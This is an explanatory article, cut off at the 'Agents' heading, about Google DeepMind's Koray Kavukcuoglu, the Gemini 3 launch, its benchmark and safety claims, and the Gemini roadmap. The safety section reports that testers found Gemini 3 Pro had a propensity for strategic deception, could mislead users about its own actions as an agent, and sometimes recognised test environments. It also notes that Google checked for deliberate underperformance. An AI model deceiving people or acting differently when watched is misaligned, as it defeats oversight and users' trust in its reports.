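# Koray Kavukcuoglu on Gemini 3, the Gemini roadmap and AGI

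## Who is Koray Kavukcuoglu, and what did he announce with Gemini 3?

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish engineer and AI researcher who has led Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's AI models, since August 2026. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the lab in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, the company's other big AI research group, in April 2023. The lab's main product is Gemini, a family of general AI models that Google has released in numbered generations since December 2023. Kavukcuoglu was the lab's chief technology officer when he co-signed the announcement of the third generation, Gemini 3, on 18 November 2025.

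### Career and offices

Kavukcuoglu worked as an aerospace engineer before he turned to AI. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* that he earned a PhD in computer science, worked at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012. There he founded the team for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Google's *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, his official biography from before his 2026 promotion, lists two breakthroughs by that team. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play old arcade games from the pixels on the screen, with no rules programmed in. WaveNet, according to Google's *AI Timeline*, is a neural network that generates raw audio waveforms and can model natural-sounding speech.

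The 2023 merger broadened his role. Hassabis, then chief executive, told staff that the research leadership would report to Kavukcuoglu, who would also lead a new Scientific Board overseeing the unit's research (Google DeepMind, 2023). By June 2025 he was chief technology officer, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave him a second, new job as chief AI architect for all of Google. Pichai's memo said he would bring the lab's models into Google's products with "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency". The job took him from London to California. Reuters (2025), which saw the memo, reported that he would answer to Pichai as architect and still to Hassabis as chief technology officer. When Gemini 3 came out five months later, Pichai and Hassabis both signed the announcement with him.

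On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the new leadership roles in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes their messages at length. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, giving up the post's "day-to-day operational responsibilities", and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers.

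Kavukcuoglu has been a senior vice president since June 2025, but he now runs a larger part of the company. He also remains chief AI architect, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, pointed out that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and has no stand-alone chief executive's title, so the lab now sits more directly under Google's management than it did under Hassabis.

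When he took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, had missed its June launch target and was still not out, Nolan reported. The lab had also lost Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. On the same day, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, was leaving to start a company with Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini co-lead. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%. A Google spokesperson told Axios (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026) that Hassabis's move and Dean's were not connected. Axios also listed public resignations over a Pentagon contract among the company's troubles that summer.

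Kavukcuoglu's own statement, which is largely a promise to ship, fits those circumstances. He said in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that his main concern was the "clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap", and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Pichai meanwhile asked Hassabis to give his full attention to the future of AGI. The two men's jobs overlap less than they did in 2025, so when Kavukcuoglu talks about AGI, he does so as the person who also has to get the next model out.

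### Terms, and the earlier Geminis

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Definitions vary widely, and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu used the term in the Gemini 3 announcement without defining it.

A multimodal model can take in or produce several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio, video and code. Albergotti (2025) explained in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* that Google put text, images, video and other media into Gemini's training data together, an approach the company calls "natively multimodal". Another approach is to train a text model and attach separate components for pictures or sound. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, gave Albergotti an example of why Google's approach might matter: a product manager uploads a screenshot of an application and has the model write the code for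 a new feature or a fix.

A reasoning mode has the model work through intermediate steps before it answers. This takes more time and computing power but tends to help with hard problems. Gemini's most expensive reasoning mode is called Deep Think. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a terminal (a text window for typing commands). If asked how to tidy an inbox, an agent opens it and starts sorting, while a chatbot gives advice. An agent's error in an early step can spoil later ones.

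Google also uses these ideas to tell the history of Gemini. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Pichai credited Gemini 1 with native multimodality and a long context window (the amount of material a model can consider at once). He wrote that Gemini 2 laid the foundation for agents and advanced reasoning, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, for more than six months. Google's description of its own March 2025 podcast episode, reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Google AI*, is more useful here than the ranking because it presents 2.5 as a multimodal "thinking model" for increasingly complex problems. Pichai wrote that Gemini 3 combines all of these abilities. Google is describing its own products, so it has an incentive to make each step look planned.

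### The announcement of 18 November 2025

The announcement is a single post with two signed parts. Pichai signed the opening note, much of which is about how many people use Google's AI products. He reported that 2 billion people a month saw AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, and that more than 650 million a month used the Gemini app. Albergotti compared the app's figure with the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. A monthly count includes people who use the app only once that month, so the real gap was probably wider than the difference between the two figures.

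Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu signed the main text "on behalf of the Gemini team". Nobody outside Google can tell which sentences, if any, either man wrote. The text is a company statement, so its best-known lines, including the opening one about AGI, are not quotations from Kavukcuoglu in the way that an interview answer is.

That main text begins with the claim that Gemini 3 is the best model in the world for multimodal understanding and Google's strongest yet for agents and for "vibe coding", which means making software by describing in ordinary language what it should do. It then gives benchmark scores and describes three groups of uses. Under learning, the model turns handwritten family recipes in several languages into a cookbook, makes interactive flashcards from research papers, and uses a video of a pickleball match to draw up a training plan. Under building, the main item is Google Antigravity,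 a new program for software developers that gives agents direct access to the code editor, terminal and browser so that they can plan software, write it and check that it runs. Under planning, the two men introduced Gemini Agent, a feature of the app that books local services or organises a mailbox while the user keeps control. The post ends with a short passage on safety testing and a list of who would get access to what.

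The list of recipients deserves a closer look, because a good deal of the launch was narrower than the headline.

| Part of the launch | Who could use it from 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) in the Gemini app | Everyone |
| Gemini 3 in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search | Subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra |
| Gemini Agent | Subscribers to Google AI Ultra |
| Gemini 3 Pro through AI Studio, the Gemini API and Gemini CLI | Developers |
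| Google Antigravity | Developers |
| Gemini 3 Pro through Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise | Business customers |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Safety testers only |

"Preview" is Google's label for a version that people can use before the company calls it finished. Pichai stressed that Google had never before put a new Gemini into Search on the first day, and Kenrick Cai of Reuters confirmed that earlier versions had taken weeks or months to reach Google's most used products. But on that first day, only paying subscribers could use Gemini 3 in Search, and only in AI Mode.

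Google held back Deep Think. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that they wanted more time for safety evaluations and testers' comments, and promised the mode to Ultra subscribers "in the coming weeks". They still published its test results alongside those of the model that was already available.

At the launch briefing, Kavukcuoglu told reporters that Gemini had set "quite a new pace", both in releasing models and in getting them to people, Cai reported. He told Albergotti, of the news site Semafor, that so many products could appear at once because the model and product teams worked closely enough that "by the time the model development is done" they had something ready to release together. Pichai had made him chief AI architect in June to shorten the path from model to product, and the launch was his first big chance to show that he had done so.

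Developers of large models cannot fully predict what a new training run will produce, or which habits of the old model will disappear and annoy the people who liked them. Kavukcuoglu also told Albergotti that Google tests a lot, inside and outside the company, but that there is "nothing that can replace hundreds of millions of users" trying things in many different ways. This is surely right about finding bugs and odd behaviour, but it also means that Google learns some things about a model only after the public has it. Google did not apply this reasoning to everything, since it gave Deep Think to testers first.

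### Where he has spoken, and to whom

Most of what he thinks about Gemini and AGI comes from a small number of conversations. The main ones are these.

- 2025, before Gemini 3: the podcast Big Technology, with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. An independent interview on research at Google, larger scale against new techniques, and the path to AGI.
- November 2025: Google's podcast *Release Notes*, with Logan Kilpatrick. A company interview, which Google's *Be in the know of what’s next* promoted under the title "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI".
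- Soon after the launch: the Financial Times, in question-and-answer form. An independent interview; OODA Loop's *Google’s Koray Kavukcuoglu* gives its subjects as his new role, Gemini 3 and progress toward AGI.
- May 2026: Kilpatrick again, this time with Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals as fellow guests. A company conversation, of which The Transcript Desk, in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, published an edited transcript.
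- 3 September 2026: *Release Notes*, his first appearance there under the new title. A company interview on frontier models, coding agents and AGI, according to the later edition of Google's *Be in the know of what’s next*.
- Autumn 2026: Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information, on stage in San Francisco. An independent interview.
- November 2026: a company podcast, which Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reported on 25 November.
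- 29 November 2026: the Financial Times. An independent interview.

Half of these are Google talking to Google. Kilpatrick works at Google DeepMind, as Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* makes clear, and since August 2026 his guest has run the place. Such a host can draw out technical detail that a newspaper reporter might miss, but he has little reason to press on a missed deadline or a weak result. In the May conversation one speaker called Gemini 3.5 "a huge step forward", and Kavukcuoglu replied that using 3.5 Flash was "a massive step forward". Nobody in the exchange asked compared with what. (By the end of that summer Shazeer had gone to OpenAI, Dean and Vinyals were on their way out, and Kavukcuoglu was the only one of the four guests staying at Google.)

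The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, from the autumn event, has no date, though Schock places Kavukcuoglu's first big appearance as head of the lab in September. Since The Information called this his first interview, either Lessin spoke to him before the *Release Notes* episode of 3 September, or The Information did not count that episode because the host was a Google employee.

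Kavukcuoglu is probably also the guest on Google DeepMind's episode "Is Gemini our path to AGI?", but this is unconfirmed. The subject fits the company podcast of November 2026, but Schock gives no title for that episode. Professor Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster from outside the lab, hosts its regular podcast. She is more independent of Kavukcuoglu than Kilpatrick is, but the lab still makes the programme.

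Another difficulty is that the accounts of the late November conversations are second-hand. Schock worked from a summary on the news site The Decoder, did not watch the video, and warns that his wording is a paraphrase. According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu thinks that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, has not arrived. Four days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. The two reports may well agree if he meant that only the full version has yet to arrive, but a paraphrase is weak evidence of his exact wording. Even in an independent interview, with the Financial Times, he said that one of the new Gemini 4 models had broken daily usage records but, as 羅 (2026) noted in *DeepMind主管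 AI已助自身改良*, did not say how many people were using it.

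## What did the launch claim, and how well were the claims supported?

Pichai introduced the announcement. In their part of it, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu cited results from twelve benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, and made several claims about safety. Where independent testers ran the same benchmarks, they got scores close to Google's. Google had weaker support for the conclusions it drew from the scores, above all about reliability, and for some of the safety claims, for which it published no figures.

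### The scores

The text of the announcement gives no scores for rival models. The table on Google DeepMind's Gemini page is more useful because it compares Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor and with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These are the table's rows for the tests mentioned in the announcement.

| Test | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
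|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer specialists' academic questions | 37.5% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer hard science questions | 91.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| MathArena Apex | Solve very hard contest mathematics | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle | 31.1% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer academic questions about images | 81.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
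| Video-MMMU | Learn something from a video and use it | 87.6% | 83.6% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall short facts from memory | 72.1% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Operate a computer through a terminal | 54.2% | 32.6% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in existing software | 76.2% | 59.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending business for a year | $5,478 | $574 | $3,839 | $1,473 |

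Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that the model "significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on every major AI benchmark". It beats 2.5 Pro on every line of Google's full table, but the margin is only 1.9 points on a test of common sense across 100 languages and cultures. The margin is nearly 23 points on MathArena Apex, where the earlier models solved almost nothing.

### Reasoning

The first score in the announcement was a rating of 1501 on LMArena, which turns its visitors' votes into Elo scores. Only the gap between two models' Elo scores matters. The higher-rated model's expected share of the votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), which is about 57% for a 50-point lead. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called 1501 a "breakthrough score" but gave no other model's rating, so readers cannot work out how often people preferred Gemini 3. People also sometimes vote for a wrong answer because they like it.

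Specialists around the world wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) because models had begun to score over 90% on popular older tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, 11 points more than GPT-5.1, and Deep Think scored 41.0%. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company to which Google had given early access, reported 37% for Gemini 3 Pro from its own run (*Gemini 3 Pro*, 2025).

However, the exam's answer key contains mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely checked 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solves one of these correctly is marked wrong. Every model is graded against the same key, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5.1 probably holds, but 37.5% is not an exact measure of what Gemini knows.

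According to the description of GPQA Diamond beside Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, experts with PhDs answer about 65% of GPQA questions correctly, and skilled non-experts with web access only 34%. This comparison is the best support for Google's phrase "PhD-level reasoning", which is fair, even modest, for exam questions. But most of the work of a doctorate is on questions that nobody has answered yet, which a test with an answer key cannot include.

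Deep Think scored 93.8% on GPQA Diamond, 1.9 points above the ordinary model. The test has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about four of them, and chance alone can easily move a score in this range by two points. The 3.5-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is less likely to be due to chance, because it amounts to nearly 90 questions on the full set of 2,500.

Deep Think's most striking result was 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the score. Deep Think could write and run code while solving the puzzles. Google's table lists no such tool for the ordinary model, which scored 31.1%, so code execution may account for some of the 14-point difference.

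### Images, video and long documents

Google had good grounds for calling Gemini 3 Pro the best model for multimodal understanding in November 2025. It led on both tests the announcement cited, and Artificial Analysis also found that it had the highest MMMU-Pro score of any model. Its largest lead was on a test the announcement left out, ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how well a model understands what is on a computer screen. An agent that operates software by clicking needs this skill more than university-level chart reading. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7%, compared with 36.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5% for GPT-5.1.

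The evidence is weaker for the context window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which the announcement listed among the model's strengths. On a test in Google's own table of finding particular passages in a very long text, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77.0% at 128,000 tokens but scored only 26.3% at a million. Google was still ahead, because neither rival could take in a million tokens, but users could not rely on the model to find everything in a text that long.

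### Coding and agents

Google claimed that Gemini 3 "tops" WebDev Arena, where people vote between web applications built by models, with a score of 1487 Elo, and that it leads Vending-Bench 2. For SWE-bench Verified, Google claimed only that it "greatly outperforms 2.5 Pro". The wording differs because this is the only row in the announcement's table where a rival did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by one point, which is five of the test's 500 problems.

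A gap that small depends on how the benchmark is run. The research group Epoch AI runs it with its own prompts and tools, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists 73% for Gemini and 71% for the Claude model, the reverse of Google's order. Google was right to be cautious, and the leading models seem to have been about equal at this kind of repair work.

Vending-Bench 2 tests whether an agent can perform consistently over a long task. The model manages a simulated vending business for a year, and the score is its average final balance. Gemini 3 Pro earned far more than its competitors. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said it could therefore better help with everyday tasks such as booking local services. That is a large inference from a simulation, and tests closer to paid work gave mixed results. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives models whole freelance projects to complete, Epoch AI lists a score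 of 1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Gemini scored 40% and Claude 43%.

The evaluation group METR measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 3 hours 44 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for 2.5 Pro and two hours for Claude. These estimates are good evidence for Google's claim of progress on longer tasks, but they assume a 50% failure rate, which few people would accept from an assistant with access to their email.

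Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on its index of ten tests, three points above GPT-5.1, and said it was the first Google language model to lead the index. The model came first on five of the ten tests and second on two agent tests. It was also among the most expensive models to run.

### "A high degree of reliability"

After listing Gemini 3 Pro's scores for reasoning, images and facts, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu concluded that it could solve complex problems on a vast range of topics "with a high degree of reliability". This is the announcement's least well supported claim about the model's abilities. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, far above the other models, but it still failed on more than a quarter of the questions.

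Artificial Analysis had a new test, AA-Omniscience, of how models respond when they don't know the answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main index adds points for right answers, subtracts as many for wrong ones, and gives zero when the model declines to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, against 39% for the previous record-holder, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI.

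Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a correct answer to 47% of the questions. It gave a wrong answer in 88% of those cases, or about 41% of the whole test, and declined or gave a partial answer in the other 6% or so. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, and *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* put Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 48%.

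Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a rate of 88%. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions correctly and so made fewer errors overall, but when it lacked the right answer, it was just as likely to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer. The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower than 41%. But users who cannot check an answer depend on the model to indicate when it is uncertain, and Gemini 3 Pro seldom did. Google has since made great progress on this, and in late 2026 two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates on a revised version of the test.

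Kavukcuoglu seems to trust widespread use more than benchmarks, given his launch-day remark about hundreds of millions of users. Albergotti added that most of Google's users probably do not know benchmarks exist and notice only the products. But wide use does not produce a published error rate, so outsiders still need benchmarks to check a company's claims.

### How the tests look in late 2026

Within a year, the best models have come close to the maximum score on several of the launch benchmarks. Epoch AI now lists top scores of 97% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on ARC-AGI-2, where Deep Think's 45.1% was described at launch as "unprecedented". Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among 147 models on Epoch's overall index when it came out, and now ranks 55th of 240.

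Defective tasks are a worse problem for SWE-bench Verified than high scores. Each task asks a model to fix a fault reported in a public software project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task didn't specify. That makes about 82 of the 500 problems defective and leaves about 418 fair ones, or 84%. The best score that Epoch AI has recorded is 83%.

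OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro, could recite details of one official repair, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification code. OpenAI competes with Google and has an interest in which tests the industry uses, but it reported the same problem in its own model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Repairs can also pass the tests without doing the job well. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four of the projects' maintainers reviewed repairs by Anthropic and OpenAI models and would have rejected many that had passed the tests.

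Google's own researchers have since made a strong case against inferring reliability from scores like those in the announcement. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, in families of four close variants. They then tested whether a model answered all the variants correctly on every repeated attempt. Small error rates add up under this rule. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% under the stricter rule.

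Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. This complicates the launch claim about multimodality, because a model can do well on MMMU-Pro's academic questions and still miscount objects such as mugs. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions answered wrongly by at least one model in a trial panel that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their figures overstate how often such errors occur in daily use. The test did not favour its makers' own models, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*: a competitor's model came first, ahead of all of Google's.

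### The safety claims

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called Gemini 3 Google's "most secure model yet". They said it was less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them), better at resisting prompt injection (instructions to the model that an attacker hides in, say, a web page or an email), and better protected against misuse for cyberattacks. For details they referred readers to the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing, limits and intended uses.

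Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has no scores for sycophancy or prompt injection. In its automated safety tests, violations of Google's content rules appear to have fallen by 10.4 points from 2.5 Pro in text conversations and risen by 3.1 points when the user supplied an image. Google's staff manually reviewed the cases where Gemini 3 Pro did worse and judged nearly all of them to be false alarms or minor. The card lists the main remaining risks as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and possibly worse behaviour in long conversations.

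A second document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), describes defences against prompt injection, including filters that look for hidden instructions and requests for the user's confirmation, but does not give the share of attacks they stop. There is a little outside evidence on sycophancy. An assessment on thezvi, the blog of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, described Gemini 3 Pro's results on SpiralBench, a test of flattery and of encouraging delusions, as middling and perhaps slightly better than 2.5 Pro's. Both claims may well be true, but readers could not independently verify the size of the improvement.

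More evidence is available on cyberattacks. The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy for testing its strongest models for dangerous abilities. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 for the 2.5 models. This put it over the alert threshold, which 2.5 Pro had also passed. It then failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulates complete attacks, so Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

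The number of solved challenges rose from 6 to 11 partly because Google gave the new model more tools and more time, and counted a challenge as solved if one attempt in 75 succeeded. Still, the model had clearly become more useful to an attacker, so "improved protection" can refer only to the safeguards around it. Google wrote that these safeguards "substantially reduce the risk" but published no measurement.

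Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off Google's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. In September 2025, Google revised the framework to give more weight to the harm it expects in the real world and less to ability alone. Gemini 3 Pro then set off no alert, even though it did better than Deep Think on a test of laboratory biology. There are good reasons for the revision, since experts who tried to get help from Gemini 3 Pro with such weapons found that it mostly saved them time and left out the details they would have needed. But nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have passed under the old rules.

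The announcement said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access, and that Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others had independently assessed the model. The Frontier Safety Framework report gives these testers' findings without saying who found what. They tested an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one. Their most important finding, that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", appears in neither the announcement nor the model card. The tests checked, among other things, whether the model would mislead a user or developer about what it had done. Google's experts agreed that this could happen, though rarely, when people used the model as an agent. They thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding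 its own situation.

Google deserves credit for publishing that, and for an appendix on a problem that affects all of these tests. In some transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it was probably in an artificial environment. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would elsewhere, or could hide an ability by failing on purpose. Google looked for deliberate failure and found none.

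Deep Think reached paying subscribers by mid-December 2025, so the extra safety testing took less than four weeks. Google DeepMind reported only that the results were "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". This is very little detail for a mode that Google had held back for safety reasons and whose predecessor had caused the alarm over weapons.

The review on thezvi gave Google credit for releasing Gemini 3's model card and safety results together with the model, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5. However, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the next version, called that version's model card "thin".

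## What did he say Gemini would do next, and what has Google shipped?

Kavukcuoglu gave his fullest account of Gemini's direction in November 2025, when he talked with Kilpatrick for nearly an hour on *Release Notes*. The full text in Wallstreetcn's *How can Gemini turn the tide?* (2025) was machine-translated, so it conveys his arguments but not his exact wording. For example, it calls Yann LeCun's lab at New York University "Youngslab". In that interview and in his talks with Kilpatrick in May and September 2026, he mostly explained priorities and the reasons for them, and seldom gave dates.

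### One model for every kind of output

Kilpatrick recalled that in December 2024 Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, had promised a unified Gemini, a single trained model that would also generate images. A year later, Kavukcuoglu said Google was getting closer. When he was a PhD student, researchers on generative models worked mainly on images because they could judge the results by eye. Progress later came faster in text, and the two fields used quite different neural network designs, or architectures. By 2025 these architectures were becoming compatible, he said, because people in both fields had learned what makes a model efficient. He gave the example of Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google made by tuning the Gemini 3 Pro architecture for pictures. A user could give it many complicated documents and get back an infographic.

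He also explained why one model for everything was still hard to build. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting itself when it is wrong, so it learns most about the kind of thing it produces. Kavukcuoglu said Gemini was good at text and code because its learning signal came from them. With images, every pixel has to look right and the whole picture has to make sense. A pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so a model can get nearly all of them right and still draw a hand with six fingers. He believed the right innovations would solve this, but he treated a single unified model as a hypothesis that researchers had to test, and said some attempts fail.

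Google announced Gemini Omni, a multimodal model that can generate and edit video, in May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. In the interview that The Transcript Desk published, Kavukcuoglu said the original Gemini mostly understood things and answered in text, while a separate model, Veo, turned text into video. He said Omni came from "training them jointly" and belongs to a different category from both, world models, which can predict or simulate how a physical scene changes over time.

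He gave two reasons why such a model has to simulate as well as understand. Researchers can watch a simulation to check whether the model understands the physics. The model can also run a scene forward and base its decisions on what happens. A robot that needs the bottom plate of a stack could simulate pulling it out, find that the stack would fall, and lift the upper plates first.

Joint training pays off only if learning one thing helps with another. Kavukcuoglu hoped that a better understanding of text would improve the simulation, and The Transcript Desk has him adding that the team saw this each time it tried. The next line, which the transcript gives to Oriol Vinyals, is almost the same sentence, so it is unclear who said it, and neither man offered a measurement. (Kilpatrick addresses Kavukcuoglu by name just before the explanation of world models, so that part is safely his.)

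Others who discussed the problem in 2026 were more cautious. In a panel at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Brichtova said that Omni's name reflected an ambition to handle every kind of input and output, with image generation and editing still to come. She said that whether to merge the models depended on how much one task helped another. Her fellow panellist Erhan said that a fast image generator and a model for 30-second 4K videos have different training needs and running costs. He thought the models might converge in five years but expected them to stay specialised over the next six months. In 凤凰网科技's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese version of a podcast interview, Vinyals said that images and video had not yet had their "GPT moment", although they hold knowledge that people have never written down.

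So far Google has merged some of its models and kept others apart. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini* still offered Omni, Nano Banana for images, Veo for video, Lyria for music and Genie for interactive worlds under separate names. Models with separate names can share technology, as with Nano Banana Pro, but Google had not replaced Veo with Omni and was still developing Genie. On 27 October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a system that simulates interactive scenes in real time, with sound and natural human movement, while Gemini models steer it. In May, Kilpatrick had asked Kavukcuoglu whether Omni contained the Genie research. Kavukcuoglu gave his definition of a world model but did not say whether Omni contained that research.

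### Code

In November 2025, Kavukcuoglu argued that a model's coding ability matters to other people as well as programmers. He said everything that happens on a laptop runs on code, so a model that writes code well can help with most of what people do there. He especially liked vibe coding because it lets people with ideas but no training build things, though he admitted that it works only most of the time.

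He thought about Antigravity, the programming tool that Pichai introduced with Gemini 3, the same way. It is a Google product that also lets the people who train the models learn from working engineers where Gemini fails. Kavukcuoglu said the Antigravity team joined only in the last two or three weeks before the release, but its comments mattered a great deal, as did those from the Search teams. He said benchmarks help push a model forward in science or mathematics, but he measured progress mainly by what scientists, lawyers, students and engineers do with the model.

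He returned to this in May 2026. The Transcript Desk quotes him as saying, "You don't want to build intelligence in a black box." He added that a lab finds the next useful features only by putting its research into products. He also described a more personal test: what he would be using for his own work the next day, and whether his colleagues would complain to him about it.

Google's feedback from Antigravity users leaves out most engineers who found a competitor's agent better, because they work and give their feedback elsewhere. A lab that is behind in coding most needs to win over those engineers.

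In November 2025 Kavukcuoglu said (if the translation is right) that Gemini 3 could meet the needs of 90% to 95% of developers, but he gave no basis for the figure. By September 2026 he told Kilpatrick that the lab had learned a lot since then about "what it means to do software engineering", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (2026). Writing a short program that runs is a small part of an engineer's job. Most of the job is changing a large body of existing code without breaking it, which takes many steps and constant checking.

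Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026, was the first big result of this shift. Vinyals said the release was primarily about coding. Flash is the smaller, faster and cheaper line of Gemini models. Google trains it by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. Vinyals had not expected the method to keep working so well, but each new Flash roughly matched or beat the previous generation's Pro. Kavukcuoglu explained such gains by saying that models must still have a lot of unused capacity, since researchers kept fitting more ability into them even though they were not much bigger than those of three or four years earlier.

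The best outside evidence on coding comes from the Gemini 4 generation. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon's score as a coding agent was about the same as those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, at about half the cost per task (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Neon also set the daily usage records in Antigravity and the Gemini app that Kavukcuoglu mentioned to the Financial Times, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

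### Agents

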